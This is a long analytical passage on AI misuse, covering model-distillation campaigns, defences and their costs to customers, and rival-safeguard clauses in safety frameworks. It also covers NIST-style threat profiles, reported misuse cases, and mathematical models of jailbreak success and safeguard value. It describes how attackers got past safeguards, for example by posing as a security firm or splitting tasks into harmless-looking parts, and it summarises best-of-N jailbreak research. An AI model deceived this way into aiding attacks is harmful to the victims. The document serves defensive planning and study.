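These are Anthropic's own counts, and they cover different periods. DeepSeek's figure rose eightyfold between the reports, which could mean more copying, better detection or both. Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in June, reporting 28.8 million exchanges from more than 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

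OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes an effort that began in early July to extract hidden reasoning. OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and traced related activity to over 15,000 users. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI linked a core cluster to individuals associated with Moonshot but could not tell whether all the operators were one actor. OpenAI did not say how many attempts succeeded.

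Moonshot told Chinese media that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from changes to the architecture, not distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce said on September 9 that the American accusations lacked factual and legal grounds, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Alibaba did not reply to the state-run Global Times for Chen and Zhang's (2026) *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. The article quotes Tian Feng, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

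The evidence that this practice occurs is stronger than the evidence against any particular company. Reuters found Chinese researchers openly describing how they used American models to produce training data, and the outside researchers confirmed that the hidden reasoning could be reached in the way described. The accusations against particular companies rest mainly on account records, network addresses and request data that only the developers hold. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions, but it competes with the companies it accuses.

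The US government has sided with the developers. In an April memo quoted by ASIS International, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged a deliberate, industrial-scale Chinese campaign. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July. The National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on September 8. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported in mid-October that the government had not put the accused developers on the Entity List, its export blacklist.

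A US rule that took effect on November 19 restricts overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. The rule targets access to chips, but Anthropic argues that copying models at scale also requires advanced chips. By late November, Zhipu's next model was late. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who described both the chip limits and the action against distillation as threats. It would be hard to separate the effects of the two measures.

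### Defences and what they cost honest customers

Developers look for suspicious patterns across accounts. According to the news site Semafor, OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers to spot customers who score the model's responses, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data. But a company testing a chatbot before launch might also score responses and generate large amounts of synthetic data. The Forum concedes that every method in its brief also has harmless uses.

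The agencies' September advisory recommends targeted changes to a model's responses when the developer suspects copying. If the developer makes these changes silently, a customer wrongly suspected of copying gets worse answers without knowing why. Claude Fable 5 angered researchers for this reason.

Rate limits do little against an attacker with thousands of accounts. At the peak of the Alibaba campaign, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 each, which a programmer running several coding agents could plausibly send. The suspicious requests OpenAI saw in late July averaged fewer than four per user over two days, so a limit strict enough to stop them would have made the service useless.

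Hiding the reasoning protects the most valuable output but makes it harder for customers to find out why the model got something wrong. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning. For new API accounts, it also stops customers from editing the instructions or messages that come before that reasoning in a conversation, so an honest developer who revises the instructions midway may have to start again. OpenAI has added a check that holds back streamed text if it might expose hidden reasoning, which probably delays some harmless answers.

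Identity checks make fake accounts more expensive to create. Anthropic can require verification when it suspects resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. It has also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, because fraudsters exploited those routes most. Honest users in these groups have to provide more personal information and may wait longer for access.

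OpenAI's contract generally forbids customers to use its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions. This gives OpenAI grounds to close a violator's account, but it does little to deter someone who signed up under a false name. A customer who reads the terms has to work out whether a small in-house model counts as a competing model.

A watermark is a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words. If a rival's model picked up the pattern in training, the developer would have evidence of copying. Watermarking slightly constrains the text customers receive, and a copier can weaken the pattern by rewording the outputs. Anthropic's published attributions rely on account and network evidence instead.

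The best evidence that these measures work comes from Anthropic, which built them. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, the company said that its new safeguards had cut the amount of data that copiers collected by around 90% to 99%. Unnamed sources said that Chinese labs then turned to OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, but no public technical record supports this claim. Anthropic similarly says that Zhipu abandoned attempts to copy Fable and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because their safeguards were weaker.

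Copiers blocked by one developer may move to the least protected model. In April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced that they would share information about copying campaigns through the Frontier Model Forum, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). Sharing information cannot do much about purchased transcripts, because the conversations came from legitimate accounts. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) identifies purchased transcripts as the hardest route to close.

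Developers can also decline to release a model widely. Anthropic reports no attempts against Mythos 5, which the public cannot use. Honest customers lose the most from this defence, since they get no access.

### Is it ordinary competition?

Distillation is legal and common. The Forum credits authorised distillation with producing models that are cheaper to operate and small enough to run on a phone. American companies also train on the outputs of Chinese models. Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its own model, according to a South China Morning Post report that Tom's Hardware cites. Companies that trained on scraped articles and pirated books are also in an awkward position to object when others train on their outputs.

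Buyers may also benefit, because copying narrows the leaders' advantage and pushes prices down. The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called Chinese open models "excellent" and urged the government to let American firms use them. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run such models, so it gains from their spread.

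The developers can reply that copying removes the incentive to pay for research. That concern is reasonable, but it also applies to much imitation that the law permits, and Anthropic has kept releasing new models despite the copying it repeatedly complains about.

The complaint about fraud is harder to answer, because stolen cards and access keys have victims whatever one thinks of distillation. Secretly forwarding customers' requests also has victims. Anthropic says the forwarded material included working passwords and internal company documents. An American official told Reuters that, in July talks with American officials, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft. Fraud might be an easier place to start, since both governments already treat it as a crime.

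### Rivals with weaker safeguards

A rival can weaken a developer's safeguards without copying anything, by releasing an equally capable model with fewer limits. Some customers will prefer that model, and misusers may move to it too (the next section covers them). The stricter developer then pays for safeguards that prevent less harm than before. Two leading developers address this possibility in their safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards a dangerous capability requires.

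The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a highly capable system in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

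Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause. If a rival crossed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards while acknowledging the overall risk and pressing the US government to regulate. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and loosened its broader commitment to pause development when it lacks adequate safeguards. It no longer promises to pause if it does not have a significant lead over its competitors.

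The argument for such clauses is that a safeguard prevents little harm if the same help is available elsewhere. Suppose a strict filter stops 100 people from getting dangerous instructions, but 90 of them get equally good instructions from a rival. The filter keeps the instructions from only 10 people, and it still blocks just as many honest customers. The argument depends on the rival's help being equally good and equally easy to find, and a developer under commercial pressure may be too quick to assume that it is.

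The clauses could also lead developers to lower their standards one after another. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer limits this, but its standards could still fall almost to those of the weakest rival. The promise also requires comparing the two companies' safeguards, which is difficult (a later section covers how testers do it), and OpenAI makes that judgement itself.

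If a rival used distillation to copy an OpenAI model's dangerous abilities and released them without safeguards, OpenAI could cite that release under its adjustment clause as a reason to relax its own safeguards. A developer could therefore end up with looser obligations because it failed to prevent copying. OpenAI could avoid this by ruling out any adjustment based on a copy of its own model, but it would then have to prove where the copy came from.

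## Anticipating criminals and state-backed groups

Unlike protesting users, criminals and state-backed groups will not tell a developer what they want, so planners have to describe them in advance, mostly from past cases. Planners usually do this with threat profiles, each a short description of one kind of attacker and how that attacker might use a model.

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025) gives a procedure for writing these profiles. It is a second draft of voluntary guidelines, and NIST took comments until March 15, 2025.

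### Writing a threat profile

NIST advises developers to begin before they train the model, by forecasting its abilities from similar models already in use and how people have misused them. They then write threat profiles, each naming the attacker, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, the tasks the model could help with, and the harm itself. Finally, they estimate the marginal risk, which is how likely and how severe the harm is, counting only what the model adds to the tools attackers already have. This risk depends on the capability gain, or how much more an attacker can do by misusing the model than with those tools.

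Developers can't study every gang, so NIST suggests grouping attackers by motive and sophistication. The same AI ability may need several attacker profiles, because a criminal and a government would use a newly discovered software flaw differently.

The example below describes a group that steals companies' data and demands money not to publish it. It draws on Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, which describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for this kind of extortion. The budget is a guess.

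| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who is the attacker? | A loose group of criminals working alone or in small teams |
| What is the aim? | Money, from ransom demands or from selling the data |
| How skilled are they? | Good at getting hold of passwords and access keys, but unfamiliar with most victims' internal systems |
| What is their budget? | Perhaps tens of thousands of dollars a year, plus AI use charged to stolen accounts |
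| What could they use without this model? | Ordinary scanning tools, hired specialists, open-weight models |
| Which tasks lead to harm? | Find a working password, get in, locate the customer records, copy them, demand payment |
| Where would the model help most? | Locating and copying records in an unfamiliar system |
| What is the harm? | Exposed personal data, ransom payments, recovery costs |

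The most useful entry is the step where the model would help an attacker most. NIST recommends looking for bottlenecks, the parts of an attack that currently hold the attacker back. Gangs collected passwords in bulk long before they had AI, and a model cannot make a victim pay. But learning how a particular company's systems were arranged used to take time or expertise. Anthropic found that operators often gave the AI a general goal and let it work out the details, sometimes without understanding the victim's system. One intruder went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

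This suggests putting the strictest safeguards on requests to explore a system and export its customer records. However, a company's own administrator makes similar requests when moving records to a new database. NIST's definition of a threat profile has no entry for honest users who need the same help, and planners would benefit from adding one.

A state-backed group can have a similar profile but call for a different safeguard. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Such a group depends on staying hidden, so its bottleneck is rebuilding its malicious software each time security products learn to recognise it. This group used AI agents to watch for detection and rework the software until the products no longer flagged it. The priority would therefore be refusing to help disguise malicious software.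 The harm is also harder to value in money. NIST suggests using what governments already spend to prevent it, or leaving money out of the estimate.

### Estimating what the model adds

NIST distinguishes three ways in which a model could increase cybercrime. Automation lets each attacker attempt more attacks, attainment makes each attempt more likely to succeed, and accessibility brings in people who could not have attacked before.

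In NIST's example, a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time. Each attack now takes 80% as long, so the attacker can attempt 1.25 times as many (1/0.8). If attacks of this kind currently cost $100 million a year, the model adds $25 million a year.

When an AI model helps criminals in several ways at once, the effects multiply. Suppose 20 gangs each attempt 50 break-ins a year, one in ten succeeds, and each success costs $1 million. That is 100 successes and $100 million in losses. With the model, each gang attempts 62.5 break-ins on average, 12% succeed, and five new gangs join. There are now 25 × 62.5 × 0.12 = 187.5 successes, so losses almost double, though no single factor rose by more than 25%.

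NIST warns that real effects will be less regular. The additional targets may be harder to break into than the earlier ones, which would make the increase smaller. Cheaper attacks may also attract more attackers, which would make it larger.

How much a new model helps attackers also depends heavily on what they can already use. Suppose an open-weight model already saves attackers 15% of their time, so they can attempt about 1.18 times as many attacks as they could without AI. A new model that saves 20% instead would let them attempt only about 6% more attacks than they can with the open-weight model.

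This kind of comparison can mislead if developers measure each new model only against the last. Ten releases that each add 6% would together add about 79%, though no single release would look alarming. To guard against this, developers could also compare each model with the tools available on a fixed earlier date.

### What the companies have observed

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group tried to break into about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security firm testing defences, and Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation.

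By NIST's arithmetic, automating 80 to 90% of an attacker's time would allow five to ten times as many attacks with the same staff. This is best treated as an upper limit, because Anthropic's 80 to 90% figure is a share of the operation, which may not match the share of human hours saved. Nobody outside the company can easily check the figure, either.

OpenAI's reports describe more ordinary uses. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes attackers adding AI to their existing methods, including a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that wanted to work faster and make fewer mistakes. Four of the ten cases in OpenAI's June 2025 report probably originated in China. Of the eight case studies in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), three concern scams and four concern covert influence campaigns, so a planner who considers only hackers would miss most of them.

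Google has reported a shift towards more automated attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs. In May 2026 the group reported a move to "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers. Google also announced the first zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that it believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google says it may have prevented this by discovering the exploit.

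These cases raise doubts about NIST's January 2025 suggestion to group attackers by sophistication. By August 2025, Anthropic had found a criminal with only basic coding skills selling ransomware written with AI. Its September 2026 report describes a single French-speaking activist who broke into at least 14 of 42 organisations connected with European politics. It also identifies two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage operation as undergraduates. Anthropic concludes that investigators can no longer infer from an attack's sophistication who is behind it. The skill entry in a profile should therefore cover what the attacker can do both with and without a model.

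Skill and equipment still matter outside computer networks. Anthropic banned a group in northern Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired one guided rocket, which apparently failed, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. All the weapons developers in Anthropic's report already had hardware and relevant expertise.

### How attackers adapt to a ban

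Some banned users come back with new accounts. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes the return of an influence operation that probably came from Russia. Others try to avoid a ban. According to Anthropic, influence operators switched between accounts, registered with foreign phone numbers and used intermediaries to hide their locations.

Stolen accounts work even better for attackers. The French-speaking activist ran his campaign for a month entirely on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, using a program that switched between keys and mixed his requests with their owners' normal traffic. Blocking a stolen key also cuts off a paying customer whose only mistake was leaving it exposed.

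Attackers also split work into harmless-looking parts. The group in Yemen spread its project over many sessions so that no single one revealed its purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests, but not all. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to get around European trade controls. He asked for price enquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers, as any purchasing department might. A planner can prepare for this by writing down the whole chain of tasks, so that reviewers know which ordinary requests become suspicious in combination (a later section covers how companies monitor for this).

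Attackers can also move to another model, and many already use several. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that people who appeared to be in China had used or tried to use its models and another American lab's in connection with an apparent surveillance operation. The returning Russian operation used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. Anthropic found that a Chinese military researcher who used Claude also ran a model on his own network, with his targeting software connected to it. The group in Yemen had built simulation tools that worked offline. Bans would have inconvenienced these users, but they already had alternatives.

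It is much less clear how well attackers manage after a ban, because a company loses sight of a group that leaves its service, and most cases in these reports end with the ban. Attackers might lose a few days or get much worse results from the next model. A developer will undervalue its safeguards if it assumes every banned attacker simply goes elsewhere, and overvalue them if it counts every ban as a prevented crime.

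### The limits of threat reports

Companies can report only the misuse they detect, and careless attackers are easier to detect. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate, for example, exposed the address of his server and the credentials for several of his bots. A planner who relies on published cases may therefore prepare for clumsier opponents than the ones who matter most. Published cases also hardly cover the use of open-weight models, because nobody has central records of it.

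Each company also chooses what to publish. Anthropic says its September 2026 cases are not typical and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. It has also published an analysis of all 832 accounts it studied after banning them for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of those accounts had used AI to write malware or other attack tools.

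This larger set avoids the problem of hand-picked stories, but it still describes only banned accounts. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a model, half to write malware and half to research targets in ways that look like ordinary browsing. If the company catches 60% of the malware writers and 30% of the others, it will ban 300 malware writers and 150 others. Two-thirds of the banned accounts will belong to malware writers, although they were half of the misusers.

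Commercial interests may also affect the selection. Reporting a disrupted attack makes a company look vigilant, and it has less reason to publish a case that it noticed too late. Anthropic and OpenAI also offer models for cyber defence, which become more attractive as the threat looks worse. This does not mean that the cases are false, and outsiders have supported parts of some of them. Anthropic says that in July 2026 Microsoft published its own account of the hotel Wi-Fi attacks used by the Russian espionage group. A tip from the investigative project All Eyes On Wagner led Anthropic to a pro-Russian media operation in the Central African Republic.

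The reports are weakest on consequences. Anthropic can see an influence campaign's articles while someone is writing them, but it depends on public sources to find out whether anyone read them. In one case it traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of the articles Anthropic identified attracted little attention, so the total would have been a poor measure of the harm.

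A lack of cases is also hard to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026. It says safeguards made the models much less useful for attacks. But Fable came out only in June, and Anthropic limited access to Mythos.

### Giving the strongest models to vetted users

If a profile shows that a model would remove an attacker's main bottleneck, the developer can limit access to people it has vetted. NIST lists this among its example measures, along with releasing a model to a small group and gradually admitting more people. Cybersecurity is a natural place to try vetting, because the ability to find flaws helps both attackers and the people who fix those flaws.

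In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave defenders access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company expected such abilities to spread before long, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and wanted defenders to have a head start. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations.

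OpenAI's Daybreak has several levels of access. According to CyberScoop, in May 2026 businesses and developers could use the standard GPT-5.5, and security professionals could apply for a version meant for defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking repairs. A third model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was in preview for specialised tasks. OpenAI later introduced two levels for approved defenders, Blue and Red. Morris explains in *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI* that Blue offers GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards adjusted for authorised security work, while Red offers specialised models for riskier research, including work that general models often refuse to do.

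Glasswing focuses on organisations whose software is widely used, so outsiders benefit mainly by installing the resulting fixes. Daybreak can reach outsiders more directly. ITPro reports that its partners build OpenAI's models into their own security products, so a customer can get some of the benefit without being vetted. Both companies decide for themselves who qualifies.

The main objection is that such programmes leave out many of the people who need help. A general model may refuse to help a small hospital's IT administrator test her own systems, while a criminal with a stolen key can use whatever its owner can. The launch partners also included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, so smaller competitors started at a disadvantage.

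A repaired browser protects everyone who updates it, which is the best argument for starting with the makers of common software. But the repair does little for a hospital if an intruder has an employee's password. In Anthropic's own account of the ShinyHunters cases, most break-ins began with stolen credentials, and no operation in the cyber part of its report needed an entirely new technique.

Flaws must also be repaired once they are found. If each of the 10,000 flaws took a programmer two days to fix, the work would take 20,000 working days, or nearly 90 years for one person. Volunteers maintain much open-source software and may not have time for this. OpenAI is working with the security firm Trail of Bits to help these maintainers make repairs, and ITPro counted more than 30 participating projects, including Python and cURL.

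OpenAI has partly accepted the objection. Its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) presents the expansion of its partner programme as a way to close a "growing defense gap". In September it committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support over six months, giving priority to defenders short of resources (Mboizi, 2026, *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*). The money helps those who cannot afford the tools, but they must still qualify as verified defenders.

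Giving more defenders access also gives attackers more approved users to target. Anthropic reports that one Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. But if each approved organisation had a 1 in 200 chance per year of having its access stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 22% with 50 organisations and about 63% with 200.

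Vetting cannot reliably detect bad intentions either. One of the extortionists in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies he had also broken into. On paper, he would have looked like a good candidate for this kind of programme.

Restricting access to a model is easier to justify while attackers have nothing comparable. Once an open-weight model can do the same work, attackers can download it, and the restrictions mainly inconvenience unapproved defenders. Developers could plan for this by stating in advance which open-weight capabilities would lead them to widen access.

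## Modelling how opponents will respond

A threat profile identifies an attacker and the step where an AI model would help them most. Planners can use mathematical models to estimate how often an attack will get through and what the attacker will do once a safeguard stops them, which the profile does not show. The simplest of these models needs only two numbers.

### Repeated tries

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

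1 − (1 − p)^k

because (1 − p)^k is the chance that every try fails. Suppose p is 0.1%. A single try almost always fails, but the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 100 tries, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000. A tester who stopped at 100 would see no success nine times out of ten and might wrongly conclude that the safeguard holds.

A hosted service can also ban accounts. Suppose each try carries a 2% chance of a ban (b), and a success counts even if the ban follows at once. The account keeps trying until it either succeeds or gets banned, and the chance that it succeeds is

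p / (p + b − pb) = 0.001 / 0.02098

or about 4.8%. An attacker therefore needs about 21 accounts on average. The result shifts a lot with either input:

| Chance of success per try | Chance of a ban per try | Chance that one account succeeds | Accounts needed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 4.8% | 21 |
| 1% | 2% | 34% | 3 |
| 0.01% | 2% | 0.5% | 201 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 33% | 3 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 101 |

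The average number of accounts is roughly 1 + b/p, so making the model ten times harder to jailbreak helps about as much as making bans ten times more likely. Bans do not change the average number of tries, which is still 1,000. They force the attacker to spread those tries over many accounts, so their value depends on what a new account costs. At $5 each, 20 replacements cost $100. If an identity check raises the price to $500, they cost $10,000. An attacker with a supply of stolen keys pays much less. (The next section covers what attacks have cost in tests.)

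Luck also makes individual results vary widely around the average. About one attacker in 21 succeeds with the first account, and more than a third have not succeeded after 21 accounts.

### Why one probability is not enough

Models resist some requests better than others. Suppose a test set contains 100 harmful requests, of which 10 get through 1% of the time and 90 never do. The average chance per try is 0.1%, as before. But after 1,000 tries at each request, those 10 have almost certainly got through, so the attack success rate is about 10%, whereas the formula predicts 63%. They also get through much sooner than the average suggests, since each has a 63% chance of doing so within 100 tries.

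Best-of-N jailbreaking, a 2024 attack that tries each harmful request many times, shows this kind of slowdown. According to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), the negative logarithm of its average success rate falls as a power law, so each tenfold increase in attempts shrinks this quantity by the same factor. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) treats it as well established that averaging over requests of unequal difficulty produces curves of roughly this shape.

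*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives each request its own chance of success and uses a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to describe how those chances vary. Testers can try each request a few times, fit the curve to the results and calculate the success rate for a much larger number of tries.

Researchers disagree about how attack success changes far beyond the tested number of tries. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that under a strong attack, the attacker's remaining failures shrink exponentially, much faster than a power law would predict. *Escaping Alignment* argues that the apparent switch from a power law to an exponential comes from the limited size of the datasets, and that the success rate never followed a clean power law. Curves that agree at 100 tries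 can differ widely at 100,000, so planners should be wary of any single extrapolation.

The measured value of p also depends on what testers count as a success. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* compared ways of scoring attacks on four commercial models. Counting every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success gave higher success rates than asking another model to judge the answers. An answer can avoid those phrases and still be useless to an attacker.

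Tries also affect one another. An attacker who finds a working prompt will use it again, so his next try is far more likely to succeed than his first. Banning one account can also show the defender other accounts that share its payment card or network address. The formula therefore predicts an attacker's first success fairly well, but it is a poor guide after that.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see in a test

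A developer may test a few thousand queries before release and then receive billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to close that gap in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Most of them work at Anthropic, and they tested its own Claude models.

An ordinary test records whether a query produced a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces one on any given try. Two queries might both produce only harmless answers in an ordinary test, even though one would produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the other once in a million.

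The method ranks the test queries by elicitation probability and measures how quickly the probability rises among the top ten. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the tenth highest probability is 10^−6 and the highest is 10^−4. Between the top 1% of queries and the top 0.1%, the size of the exponent falls by one third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it falls by the same fraction with every further tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries would then have an exponent of about −2.7, or a probability of 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 would have an exponent of about −1.8, or 1.7%. The actual method fits a line through all ten of the highest results, so it depends less on any two of them.

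The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs such as the worst flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three distributions, and Jones and colleagues use the Gumbel.

They also calculate aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of n queries produces the harmful answer when each gets a single reply:

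1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This is the repeated-try formula with a separate probability for each query. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance, the aggregate risk is 63%, although no single query looks dangerous.

To check the forecasts, the team had an AI model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples of these queries and checked them against much larger samples. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, while a simpler method based on a bell curve did so 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

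The forecasts for the worst query were off by about fiftyfold on average, but most of these probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was under 0.02. The main experiments measured only the chance of one particular harmful sentence, so they missed answers that gave the same information in other words. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any answer that contained a telltale keyword. Its forecasts were right three times out of four about whether the worst query's chance of producing such an answer would pass 50%.

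A tenfold error in a forecast would change the 21 accounts in the table above to either 3 or 201. Forecasts this rough can show whether a model is nearly safe enough or far from it, but they can't settle a close decision.

A more basic problem is that Jones and colleagues draw the test queries and the later queries from the same source. They acknowledge that real attackers may change their queries in response to the model, but did not study this. They also suggest that developers keep forecasting after release, using the queries they actually receive, which would capture some of these changes.

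### From red-team effort to estimated harm

A planner also needs to know how much harm successful attacks would do. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how to use a red team's working hours to estimate that harm in dollars or lives. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Their example involves a hypothetical developer and novice attackers with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

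The red team receives a set of harmful requests, which it can work on in any order, and tries to get useful answers by any means an attacker could use. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an answer from the same model without safeguards. The results give a curve for each tester of requests fulfilled against hours spent.

Actual bans would keep interrupting the testers, so the developer tells them when they would have lost an account and adds the replacement time to their total. A separate team works out that time. If a new account takes three hours to set up, 20 replacements add 60 hours to the attack. The testers should hold no shares in the company, since they might otherwise prefer the model to pass.

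Experts then estimate how many people attempt the harm each year (a), the damage from each success (D), how much time attackers are willing to invest, and how the chance of success p(t) grows with the time t. If f(t) is the distribution of time invested, the annual risk R is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the chance of success averaged over attackers who invest different amounts of time. The developer calculates R for a world without its assistant and for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the risk the assistant adds, which Clymer and colleagues call uplift.

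As an invented example, suppose 100 people a year make an attempt and each success does $10 million of damage:

| Time invested | Share of attackers | Success without the assistant | Success with it, no safeguards | Success with it and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 3 months | 40% | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 9 months | 10% | 6% | 30% | 10% |
| Expected successes a year | | 1 | 8 | 1.8 |
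| Expected damage a year | | $10 million | $80 million | $18 million |

The last column depends on the red team. Suppose its members spent two hours getting around safeguards for every hour of useful work. An attacker then moves at a third of the speed, so nine months gets him as far as three months would without safeguards, and his chance of success is 10%. The one-month attacker makes only ten days' worth of progress, which is less than the two weeks that the model treats as the minimum for success. The assistant adds $8 million of expected damage a year with safeguards and $70 million without them. (The paper's printed formula for the world without the assistant uses the success curve for the unsafeguarded assistant. That looks like a slip, since its definitions call for the first success column here.)

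A developer whose limit was $20 million could release this assistant but would still need to know how quickly the risk could rise. Clymer and colleagues therefore simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes every safeguard useless. The risk rises gradually because attackers still need weeks or months to finish their projects. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the limit. They allow the developer one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access, so the plan passes.

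That margin depends on attacks being slow. The intruder in the previous section took about three hours to go from one stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems, so a one-month repair would come too late to stop him. Clymer and colleagues leave fast attacks as an open problem.

They also say that some of their assumptions are false, but that a developer can make all of them cautious. The simulation, for instance, assumes that the number of attempts stays the same after the jailbreak appears, but a jailbreak that anyone can copy would probably attract people who would not otherwise have tried. The inputs are also weak because they rest largely on expert judgement. If the experts underestimate the number of attempts by a factor of ten, the damage estimate will be too low by the same factor. Still, critics of the $8 million figure can point to the input they think is wrong,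 which is harder to do with a general assurance that the safeguards are strong.

### Committing first

Clymer and colleagues also assume that attackers send the same requests as they would to an unprotected model but take longer. Real attackers may change their method or go elsewhere, and game theory offers a way to predict which. In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first, and the followers see that move before choosing their own. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives an example from economics in which a company gains an advantage by setting its output before its rivals do. A developer is the leader whenever attackers can probe a safeguard it has already deployed.

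Suppose a chatbot company is choosing between two filters to stop fraudsters. The narrow filter blocks known scam prompts and costs little to run. The broad filter also blocks requests that resemble them, which annoys honest customers. A fraudster can carry on as before, disguise his requests or move to another service. In each cell of the payoff table, the first number is the company's payoff and the second is the fraudster's.

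| | Carry on as before | Disguise requests | Switch service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | −1, 0 | −8, 5 | −1, 1 |
| Broad filter | −4, 0 | −9, −2 | −4, 1 |

The company should choose the broad filter because the fraudster chooses his response after meeting the filter. Against the narrow filter, he disguises his requests and gains 5, and the company loses 8. Against the broad filter, disguise is too much trouble, so he leaves and the company loses only 4. The narrow filter is better for the company within each column, but that comparison holds the fraudster's response fixed.

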